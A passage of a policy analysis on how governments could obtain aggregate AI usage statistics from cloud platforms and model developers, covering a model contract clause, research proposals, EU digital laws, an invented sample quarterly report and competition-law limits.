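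One is that usage data is less relevant to a purchase than pricing data. An agency can use a discount given to a bank to judge whether it is paying too much, but knowing the share of banks that use Claude to process loans doesn't help it much in buying anything. BSA also argues that federal law favours ordinary commercial terms, and that agencies should add only clauses that the law requires or that are common in the market. BSA has an obvious interest in that reading, but an agency would still need to answer it.

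The California ruling suggests a similar limit. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the statute he relied on did not authorize this. The case concerned a boycott rather than a reporting duty, but a court could also ask whether a statute authorizes a purchasing term that covers much of a vendor's private business.

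The vendor's contracts with its other customers also limit what a government buyer can obtain. AWS promises to keep the bank's content confidential unless the law or a binding government order requires otherwise, and a term that AWS accepted to win a government contract is neither. AWS could therefore agree to report total tokens, which its promise does not cover, but would have trouble justifying a study of the bank's prompts. A statutory reporting duty would avoid this problem because it would be law.

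The company that signs the government contract may not have the usage data, because agencies often buy through a reseller or an integrator. BSA says these contractors generally have no leverage over the developers of the models they use, so a duty written for the contractor might never bind the company that can measure usage.

Finally, vendors can refuse a buyer's terms, as Anthropic did with the Defense Department despite having an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department could turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it almost immediately. A buyer that wants statistics is in a worse position, because a competitor can supply a replacement model but not the first vendor's figures.

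Buyers could take a softer approach and give bidders credit for publishing totals for their whole service. Vendors with good records would have a reason to publish, and those with strict confidentiality promises to customers could still compete. But the results would be patchy, and vendors could choose the figures that made them look best.

### A clause that would permit sharing

An agency can do more with its own data. The following clause assumes that the benefits agency uses a platform-operated service such as Bedrock.

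1. The agency allows the platform to count its requests and tokens for each AI model. Software may also sort a sample of the requests into the categories listed in this contract. No person may read requests for this purpose.
2. The platform may combine the counts with those of other customers and publish the totals or give them to the model's developer. For these totals only, this permission overrides terms that forbid mixing the agency's data with other data or using it for business decisions.
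3. The platform may not pass on prompts, outputs or any figure for the agency alone, except to the agency.
4. The platform may release a total only if it covers at least 50 organisations and none of them accounts for more than a fifth of it.
5. The permission does not cover classified systems. The agency may exclude other systems without giving a reason, but must do so before the year begins.
6. The platform may release totals once a year, at least six months after the year ends.
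7. Every three months, the platform must give the agency its own counts.
8. A platform or developer that cannot or will not do its part must explain why in writing, and the agency may publish the explanation.

The second paragraph includes the override because of GSA's drafts. Without it, adding the agency's count to a bank's might amount to mixing government data with another customer's, and a developer that used the total to plan its next model might break the ban on business uses.

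**Secrecy.** The volume of use can be sensitive. If an agency that drafts economic sanctions suddenly tripled its use of AI, a foreign government might guess that an announcement was coming. Annual figures released after a six-month delay would be of little help in predicting one. Category names could also reveal sensitive information, so the agency should approve the list before it signs the contract.

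Excluding classified systems leaves a large gap, since the clause would have produced no information about the military uses at issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The department could still publish a very general figure of its own, such as the number of classified systems that use a language model, if it decided that even this was safe.

Once the agency holds its own counts, journalists can request them under freedom of information law. For a benefits agency, that is a good reason to keep the seventh paragraph, since the public has a legitimate interest in knowing how often software summarises people's claims. Some officials would see it as a reason to delete the paragraph.

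The United States has only 15 cabinet departments, so a table of federal departments could never meet the 50-organisation minimum. The platform would have to add state governments, cities or public universities. It should not reach 50 by counting each office of a department separately.

The limits in the fourth paragraph would not be enough if agencies could withdraw at any time. If 60 public bodies used 500 billion tokens in February and the benefits agency accounted for 80 billion, its 16% share would be below the limit of a fifth. But if it withdrew in March and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 420 billion, and anyone who knew about the withdrawal could work out the agency's usage. Annual totals and annual exclusions make this harder, because other customers' usage will also have changed, but not impossible, so a cautious platform would also round the totals.

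A platform is free to ignore most of the clause, which only grants permission. The seventh paragraph imposes a duty, and the token count would be hard to refuse because the platform already needs it for billing. A platform could more plausibly object to sorting requests by task, which means running extra software on data it has promised to protect. A reseller would need the platform's help to do either. The June draft would let contractors rely on other companies' written confirmation that those companies had met their own duties, and an agency could accept something similar here.

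If the platform refused every request, the agency could still count usage from its own logs. GSA or OMB could collect the counts from many agencies and publish the totals without any vendor's agreement. This is probably the most reliable use of the government's position as a buyer, though the figures would cover only government work. The agencies would need to use the same categories and keep their logs long enough, and both are easier to arrange before they sign the contracts.

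## Proposals to require aggregate usage reports

A government agency can use its contracts to publish figures on its own AI use, but learning how banks and hospitals use AI would probably require a law. None of the European and American laws described so far requires a cloud platform to report how much its customers use each model. Researchers have proposed related rules since 2024, mostly to address other gaps. The closest proposal is a short position paper, not a draft law.

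### The 2024 proposals

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments have concentrated on testing models before release and know little about what happens after. They want governments to find out how companies build models into products, how people use those products and what harm results, and to connect this information. In one of their examples, many employers screen CVs with the same few systems. A bias in one system could affect applicants at every employer that uses it, and usage figures could alert a regulator to the risk.

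The proposals distinguish between the developer, the "model host" and the company that builds the application. The host would supply usage volume, sector and location, and the company that built the application would supply the purpose of a request. For the bank's use of Claude on Bedrock, AWS would report the number of tokens used and the bank would explain what they were for.

Stein and colleagues leave open whether reporting should be compulsory. As a model for voluntary reporting, they suggest the arrangement under which payment companies give aggregated data to Britain's Office for National Statistics. The office can also compel businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Voluntary reporting is more flexible, but a government may hear mostly from companies it has good relations with.

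*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks against money laundering. The companies would keep records, check who their customers are and sometimes cut them off. Regulators now rely heavily on what developers say about themselves, while cloud companies already hold billing and technical data. The paper argues that a cloud company could probably use that data to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one at scale, and how much computing power it used, without reading the customer's code.

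This proposal covers AI developers that rent computers, rather than customers such as a bank that buys summaries. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, as Bedrock does, but add that similar methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. They are also cautious about routine reporting, and in many cases would have cloud companies keep their records and release them only under existing legal powers. But they see a use for aggregated, anonymised computing data in policymaking. Their paper is good evidence that platforms can count usage, but weaker support for requiring them to report on ordinary customers.

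*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers regularly publish reports answering a fixed set of questions from the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Fixed questions stop a company from reporting only what flatters it. The proposal mostly assumes that developers already have the answers. It treats cloud platforms as places to post the reports, because a customer who gets Llama through Azure may never visit Meta's website. A developer that could not or would not answer a question would keep the field in the report and, where possible, explain why it was unanswered.

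### Later research and the bills of 2026

Newer work adds some practical detail. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee models in use, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI already count tokens for each request. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which covers AI that developers use themselves, recommends putting the more sensitive material in a confidential annex for regulators and keeping the rest suitable for a public summary. This format could also work for platforms.

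Other researchers have focused on reporting harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that developers could be required to report incidents, while downstream companies and individuals report voluntarily. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from people affected by an AI system and analysing them together. One of its examples is VAERS, the American system for reporting reactions to vaccines.

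Usage figures could partly offset two weaknesses of incident reports. First, people may not file them. The California report cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. Platforms, by contrast, meter usage whether or not anybody notices a problem. Second, incident reports don't show how often a system was used. A hundred complaints about loan software would be much more alarming after 1,000 decisions than after ten million.

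A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions to federal surveys, encourage companies to share data on AI adoption, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

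New York's legislature passed a stronger version in June. Businesses with more than 50 employees would have to file annual reports on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

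| Proposal | Who would report | Does it reach Claude on Bedrock? |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Hosts, application builders and developers | Yes, with AWS as the host |
| Heim and colleagues | Cloud companies, about AI developers | No, though the methods might carry over |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers | Only where Anthropic has the data |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Developers, with voluntary reports from users | For incidents, not ordinary use |
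| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Employers, partly by choice | Only through the bank |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Employers with more than 50 employees | Only through the bank |

Asking the bank is useful because it knows why it uses Claude and whether anyone checks the summaries. But a bank that buys loan software from a supplier may not know which model the software uses, and it does not know what other banks are doing.

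### Who should receive the figures?

The narrowest rule would require platforms that run other companies' models, such as AWS, to send each developer the usage totals for its own models. AWS's customer terms already allow it to share token totals, but sharing task categories would require a new clause or a statute. The rule would also have to lift AWS's limits on what sellers may do with such figures, or sellers such as Anthropic could not pass them on.

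Anthropic's sales staff would be the most likely to misuse such a report. If it showed insurers' use of Bedrock growing quickly, they could offer insurers a discount to move to Anthropic's own service, and AWS would have paid for a competitor's market research. A reporting requirement would also be politically difficult because AWS hosts Alibaba's Qwen models, and Congress is unlikely to order an American company to send Alibaba a quarterly breakdown of which American industries use them.

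Reporting to a regulator avoids both problems. The law could require platforms to report on the models they run and developers to report on the services they run. A single legal duty would fall within the exceptions in the customer terms. In Europe, that duty would need to come from EU or national law.

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer could reasonably fear that government officials would use a list of the industries that depend on its models to put pressure on it. A statistical office would be a safer recipient than an agency that awards contracts or brings cases, provided the law barred it from sharing company figures. Stein and colleagues warn, however, that when governments have promised full confidentiality for monitoring products after sale, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety.

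Publishing all the figures would let outsiders check how the regulator used them, but it would also reveal them to every competitor, and no contract could limit how readers used them. In the United States, companies might argue that the rule violated the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court has used several standards for disclosure rules, all of which require the government to show that the rule is properly tailored to an important enough goal. Requiring a token count should be easier to defend than requiring a statement on a disputed subject, but a court would still ask what purpose the count served.

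The most workable arrangement is probably a mixture. Platforms would file one report with a statistical office, which would send each developer the totals for its own models and publish a coarser table later. Two European laws give some idea of how the public and private parts might go. (Drug safety is an older precedent, but it depends mainly on people noticing harm, while a usage report depends on meters.)

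### Social media reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish transparency reports twice a year. In the first round, 19 platforms reported how many people moderated content in each language, how much content they removed, how often they made mistakes and how long enforcement took.

The most revealing report came from X, which had over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but no more than two each for several other languages, including Italian, Dutch and Polish. Italian users might have suspected this but had no way to show it. The figures were also hard to manipulate because they were simple headcounts.

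The law replaced a voluntary practice that had started to fail. Google published an early transparency report in 2010, and 88 technology companies had followed by 2021. New voluntary reporting then fell steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency site. AI developers could likewise stop publishing voluntary usage figures once those figures become embarrassing.

Removal and error rates were less useful than headcounts. Bommasani and colleagues describe how social media companies had long chosen their own definitions and methods, so readers could not properly compare companies. Outsiders also rarely had enough access to check the numbers, and some critics regarded the reports as marketing. The Commission adopted standard templates in November 2024, about a year after the first reports under the Act. For AI reports, it would be better to settle the definitions before the first deadline and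 give an auditor access to the meters.

### Data rights under the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). They are the first cloud services to come under this competition law, and they have six months to comply.

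The designation may matter a good deal to AI developers because Article 6(10) lets a business that sells through a gatekeeper request free and continuous access to the data that it and its users generate there. According to Mondaq's *Gateways Not Gatekeepers*, the aim is to reduce the imbalance of power between platforms and the businesses that depend on them. If Anthropic counts as a business user of AWS, and the bank as an end user of Claude, Anthropic could ask AWS for figures on Claude's European use, so the law would already require part of the narrowest design.

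That reading is far from certain. A bank that uses a cloud service to serve its own clients may be a business user, and Article 6(10) might then not treat its activity as that of Anthropic's end user. Access to personal data would also require the end user's consent. Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's obligations were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well the Act suits them.

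Article 6(9) offers another route by letting an end user have a gatekeeper send its data to a company of its choice, continuously and without charge. In draft guidelines written with the Commission, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) interprets this to include data the user provides and activity the gatekeeper observes, but not anything the gatekeeper infers. So if the bank qualified, it could probably have AWS send Anthropic its token counts, but not how AWS had classified the bank's prompts by task. Anthropic would have to persuade customers one at a time, and the total would cover only those who agreed.

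Article 6(2) of the Act, in the copy published by Hannes Snellman, also forbids a gatekeeper from using business users' non-public data to compete with them. If this covers model developers, Amazon could not use non-public data on Claude's sales on Bedrock to plan its own Nova models.

Experience with other gatekeepers suggests that a right to data can disappoint in practice. Advertisers gained access to detailed information about their adverts but still report "persistent issues in obtaining sufficiently granular and comparable data", according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The data also goes privately to each business, so the public learns little from it.

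The user threshold also let cloud services escape automatic designation for years, partly because they sell through enterprise contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission needed a year-long investigation to bring AWS and Azure under the law, and Google Cloud is still not covered. A reporting law for AI should therefore use a threshold that platforms can measure, such as tokens processed or revenue from hosted models, rather than the number of end users.

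### A quarterly report, field by field

The invented report below covers one developer's models on one cloud platform. Whoever runs the model would file the report, so a service such as Claude Platform on AWS would appear only in Anthropic's filing, which avoids double counting.

| Field | Entry for January to March 2028 |
|---|---|
| Tokens by model | Large model, 12 trillion; small model, 28 trillion |
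| Customer's sector, by tokens | Software 40%; finance 20%; health 10%; government 5%; other or unknown 25% |
| Country group, by tokens | North America 55%; European Union 25%; other high-income countries 15%; rest of the world 5% |
| Task category, by requests | Programming 35%; writing and summarising 25%; data analysis 20%; customer service 10%; other or unclear 10% |
| Enforcement actions | 340 warnings; 45 suspensions, of which 9 reversed on appeal |

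**Tokens by model** is the easiest field, but it still needs a definition. *Beyond Training* shows that Anthropic reports new input, text stored for reuse, output and "thinking" tokens separately. Suppose the bank sends a stored 20,000-token lending manual with each 3,000-token application and gets back a 500-token summary. The request uses 23,500 tokens if the manual counts and 3,500 if it doesn't. Two platforms with identical customers could therefore report totals that differ almost sevenfold, so the form should separate stored text from the rest. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the field is better for tracking one model over time than for comparing Claude with GPT.

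Developers would object that competitors could use the field to see which models are selling. The host already has this information, so the objection applies mainly to publication. The statistical office could promptly give Anthropic the figures for each model, then publish a single total for all Anthropic models six months later.

Stein and colleagues suggest using standard industry codes to report usage by sector, which a platform could assign from its customer records. But the code identifies the buyer's industry, not the industry where the model is used. If a software company builds a claims tool for hospitals, all its tokens count as software, so the 40% in the example could include a lot of medical use. Asking the largest software customers each year whom they serve would help, but it would add another form to fill in.

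Customer secrecy is a serious objection to aggregate usage reports only where a group is small or one customer dominates it. For example, if a tax agency used 1.5 trillion of the government sector's 2 trillion tokens, the office publishing the report would have to combine government with another sector first.

The billing address is the sensible basis for assigning customers to country groups because the platform already has it and does not need to track anyone. But a Dutch bank might pay from Amsterdam, have its requests processed in Frankfurt and employ the people who send them in Mumbai. The billing address is therefore less suitable for comparing regional AI use with jobs and incomes, as Stein and colleagues would like to do with location data. Economists would still need surveys for that.

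**Task category** is the most informative field and the hardest to justify to customers, since software has to read their prompts to determine it. At the price Anthropic reported for its Clio system in 2024, sorting a random sample of 200,000 requests would cost about $100. Sampling would add an error of only about 0.2 percentage points to the 35% figure for programming, or somewhat more because requests from the same customer tend to be alike. Building the system, testing it and obtaining legal permission would cost much more than running it.

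A platform could still fill in the field under zero data retention (ZDR), since a classifier could add one to a count and keep nothing else. But the platform would have to measure the classifier's accuracy on invented requests, or on traffic from customers who agreed to a review. An AI agent may also send hundreds of requests during one job, many of which make little sense alone, so the "unclear" category could become large.

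Some customers would still refuse on principle because they bought ZDR so that nothing but the model would process their text. The law could let them exclude sensitive systems if the platform reported how much traffic was missing. If customers excluded 20% of requests, programming's true share could be anywhere from 28% to 48%. Because that range is so wide, a legislature might do better to start with the fields that come from billing records and test this one on volunteers.

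If platforms reported their enforcement actions, a rise from 45 suspensions to 90 could mean that misuse had doubled or that detection had improved. Stein and colleagues add that companies might look less hard for misuse if they had to report what they found. Social media companies partly address this problem by having people review a random sample of posts to estimate how many violations their usual systems miss, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Under zero data retention (ZDR), there is no stored sample to review. An auditor could instead send known examples of misuse from test accounts and publish the share that the platform caught, in broad categories that would not help attackers much.

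The form would also have to account for the new monitoring systems. Where alerts go to the customer, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a count of suspensions would miss most of what happened. The number of alerts and the share that customers answered within a week would be more useful. Where only the customer knows whether it has read an alert, the platform would need a way for customers to confirm that they have.

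### Competition law

A company that files figures because a statute requires it is not colluding, but publishing those figures could still help rivals coordinate. In health care guidance issued in 1996 and withdrawn in 2023, the US antitrust agencies considered a survey safe only if its data were more than three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any figure.

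Hosted models would probably fail that test. AWS has about 28% of the global cloud market, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to Kirkwood, and the market for hosting leading AI models may well be more concentrated. If only those three reported, AWS could subtract its own tokens from the published total and learn how many Microsoft and Google had processed together. If only two reported, each could work out the other's exact figure. Delaying and rounding the figures would help. For very concentrated markets, the office might publish growth rates instead of totals.

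### Would the reports make AI safer?

A quarterly total would not reveal that a thief was using the bank's access key or that the bank's loan software disadvantaged applicants with foreign-sounding names. Those who support mandatory reporting mainly to stop attacks would probably do better to focus on safety signals. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that figures on total use are coarse and that a survey may be enough.

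The better argument for requiring aggregate usage reports is that when a regulator learns of a fault in one model, it needs to know how many other organisations rely on that model for the same purpose. Surveys are slow, and many respondents would not know which model their software uses. A platform could often tell from its own records which customers use the model, though not always what they use it for.

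The one-page report would not show how many lenders used the large model to judge loan applications either. It shows only that finance customers used 8 trillion tokens and that a quarter of all requests involved writing or summarising. Breaking the figures down by every combination of model, sector and task would create hundreds of small groups and put customers' secrets at risk. A legal power to ask a specific follow-up question after an incident would be more useful for safety than a longer form. The bank's supervisor could ask AWS how many other lenders used the same version of Claude, and AWS could warn those lenders without giving anyone their names.
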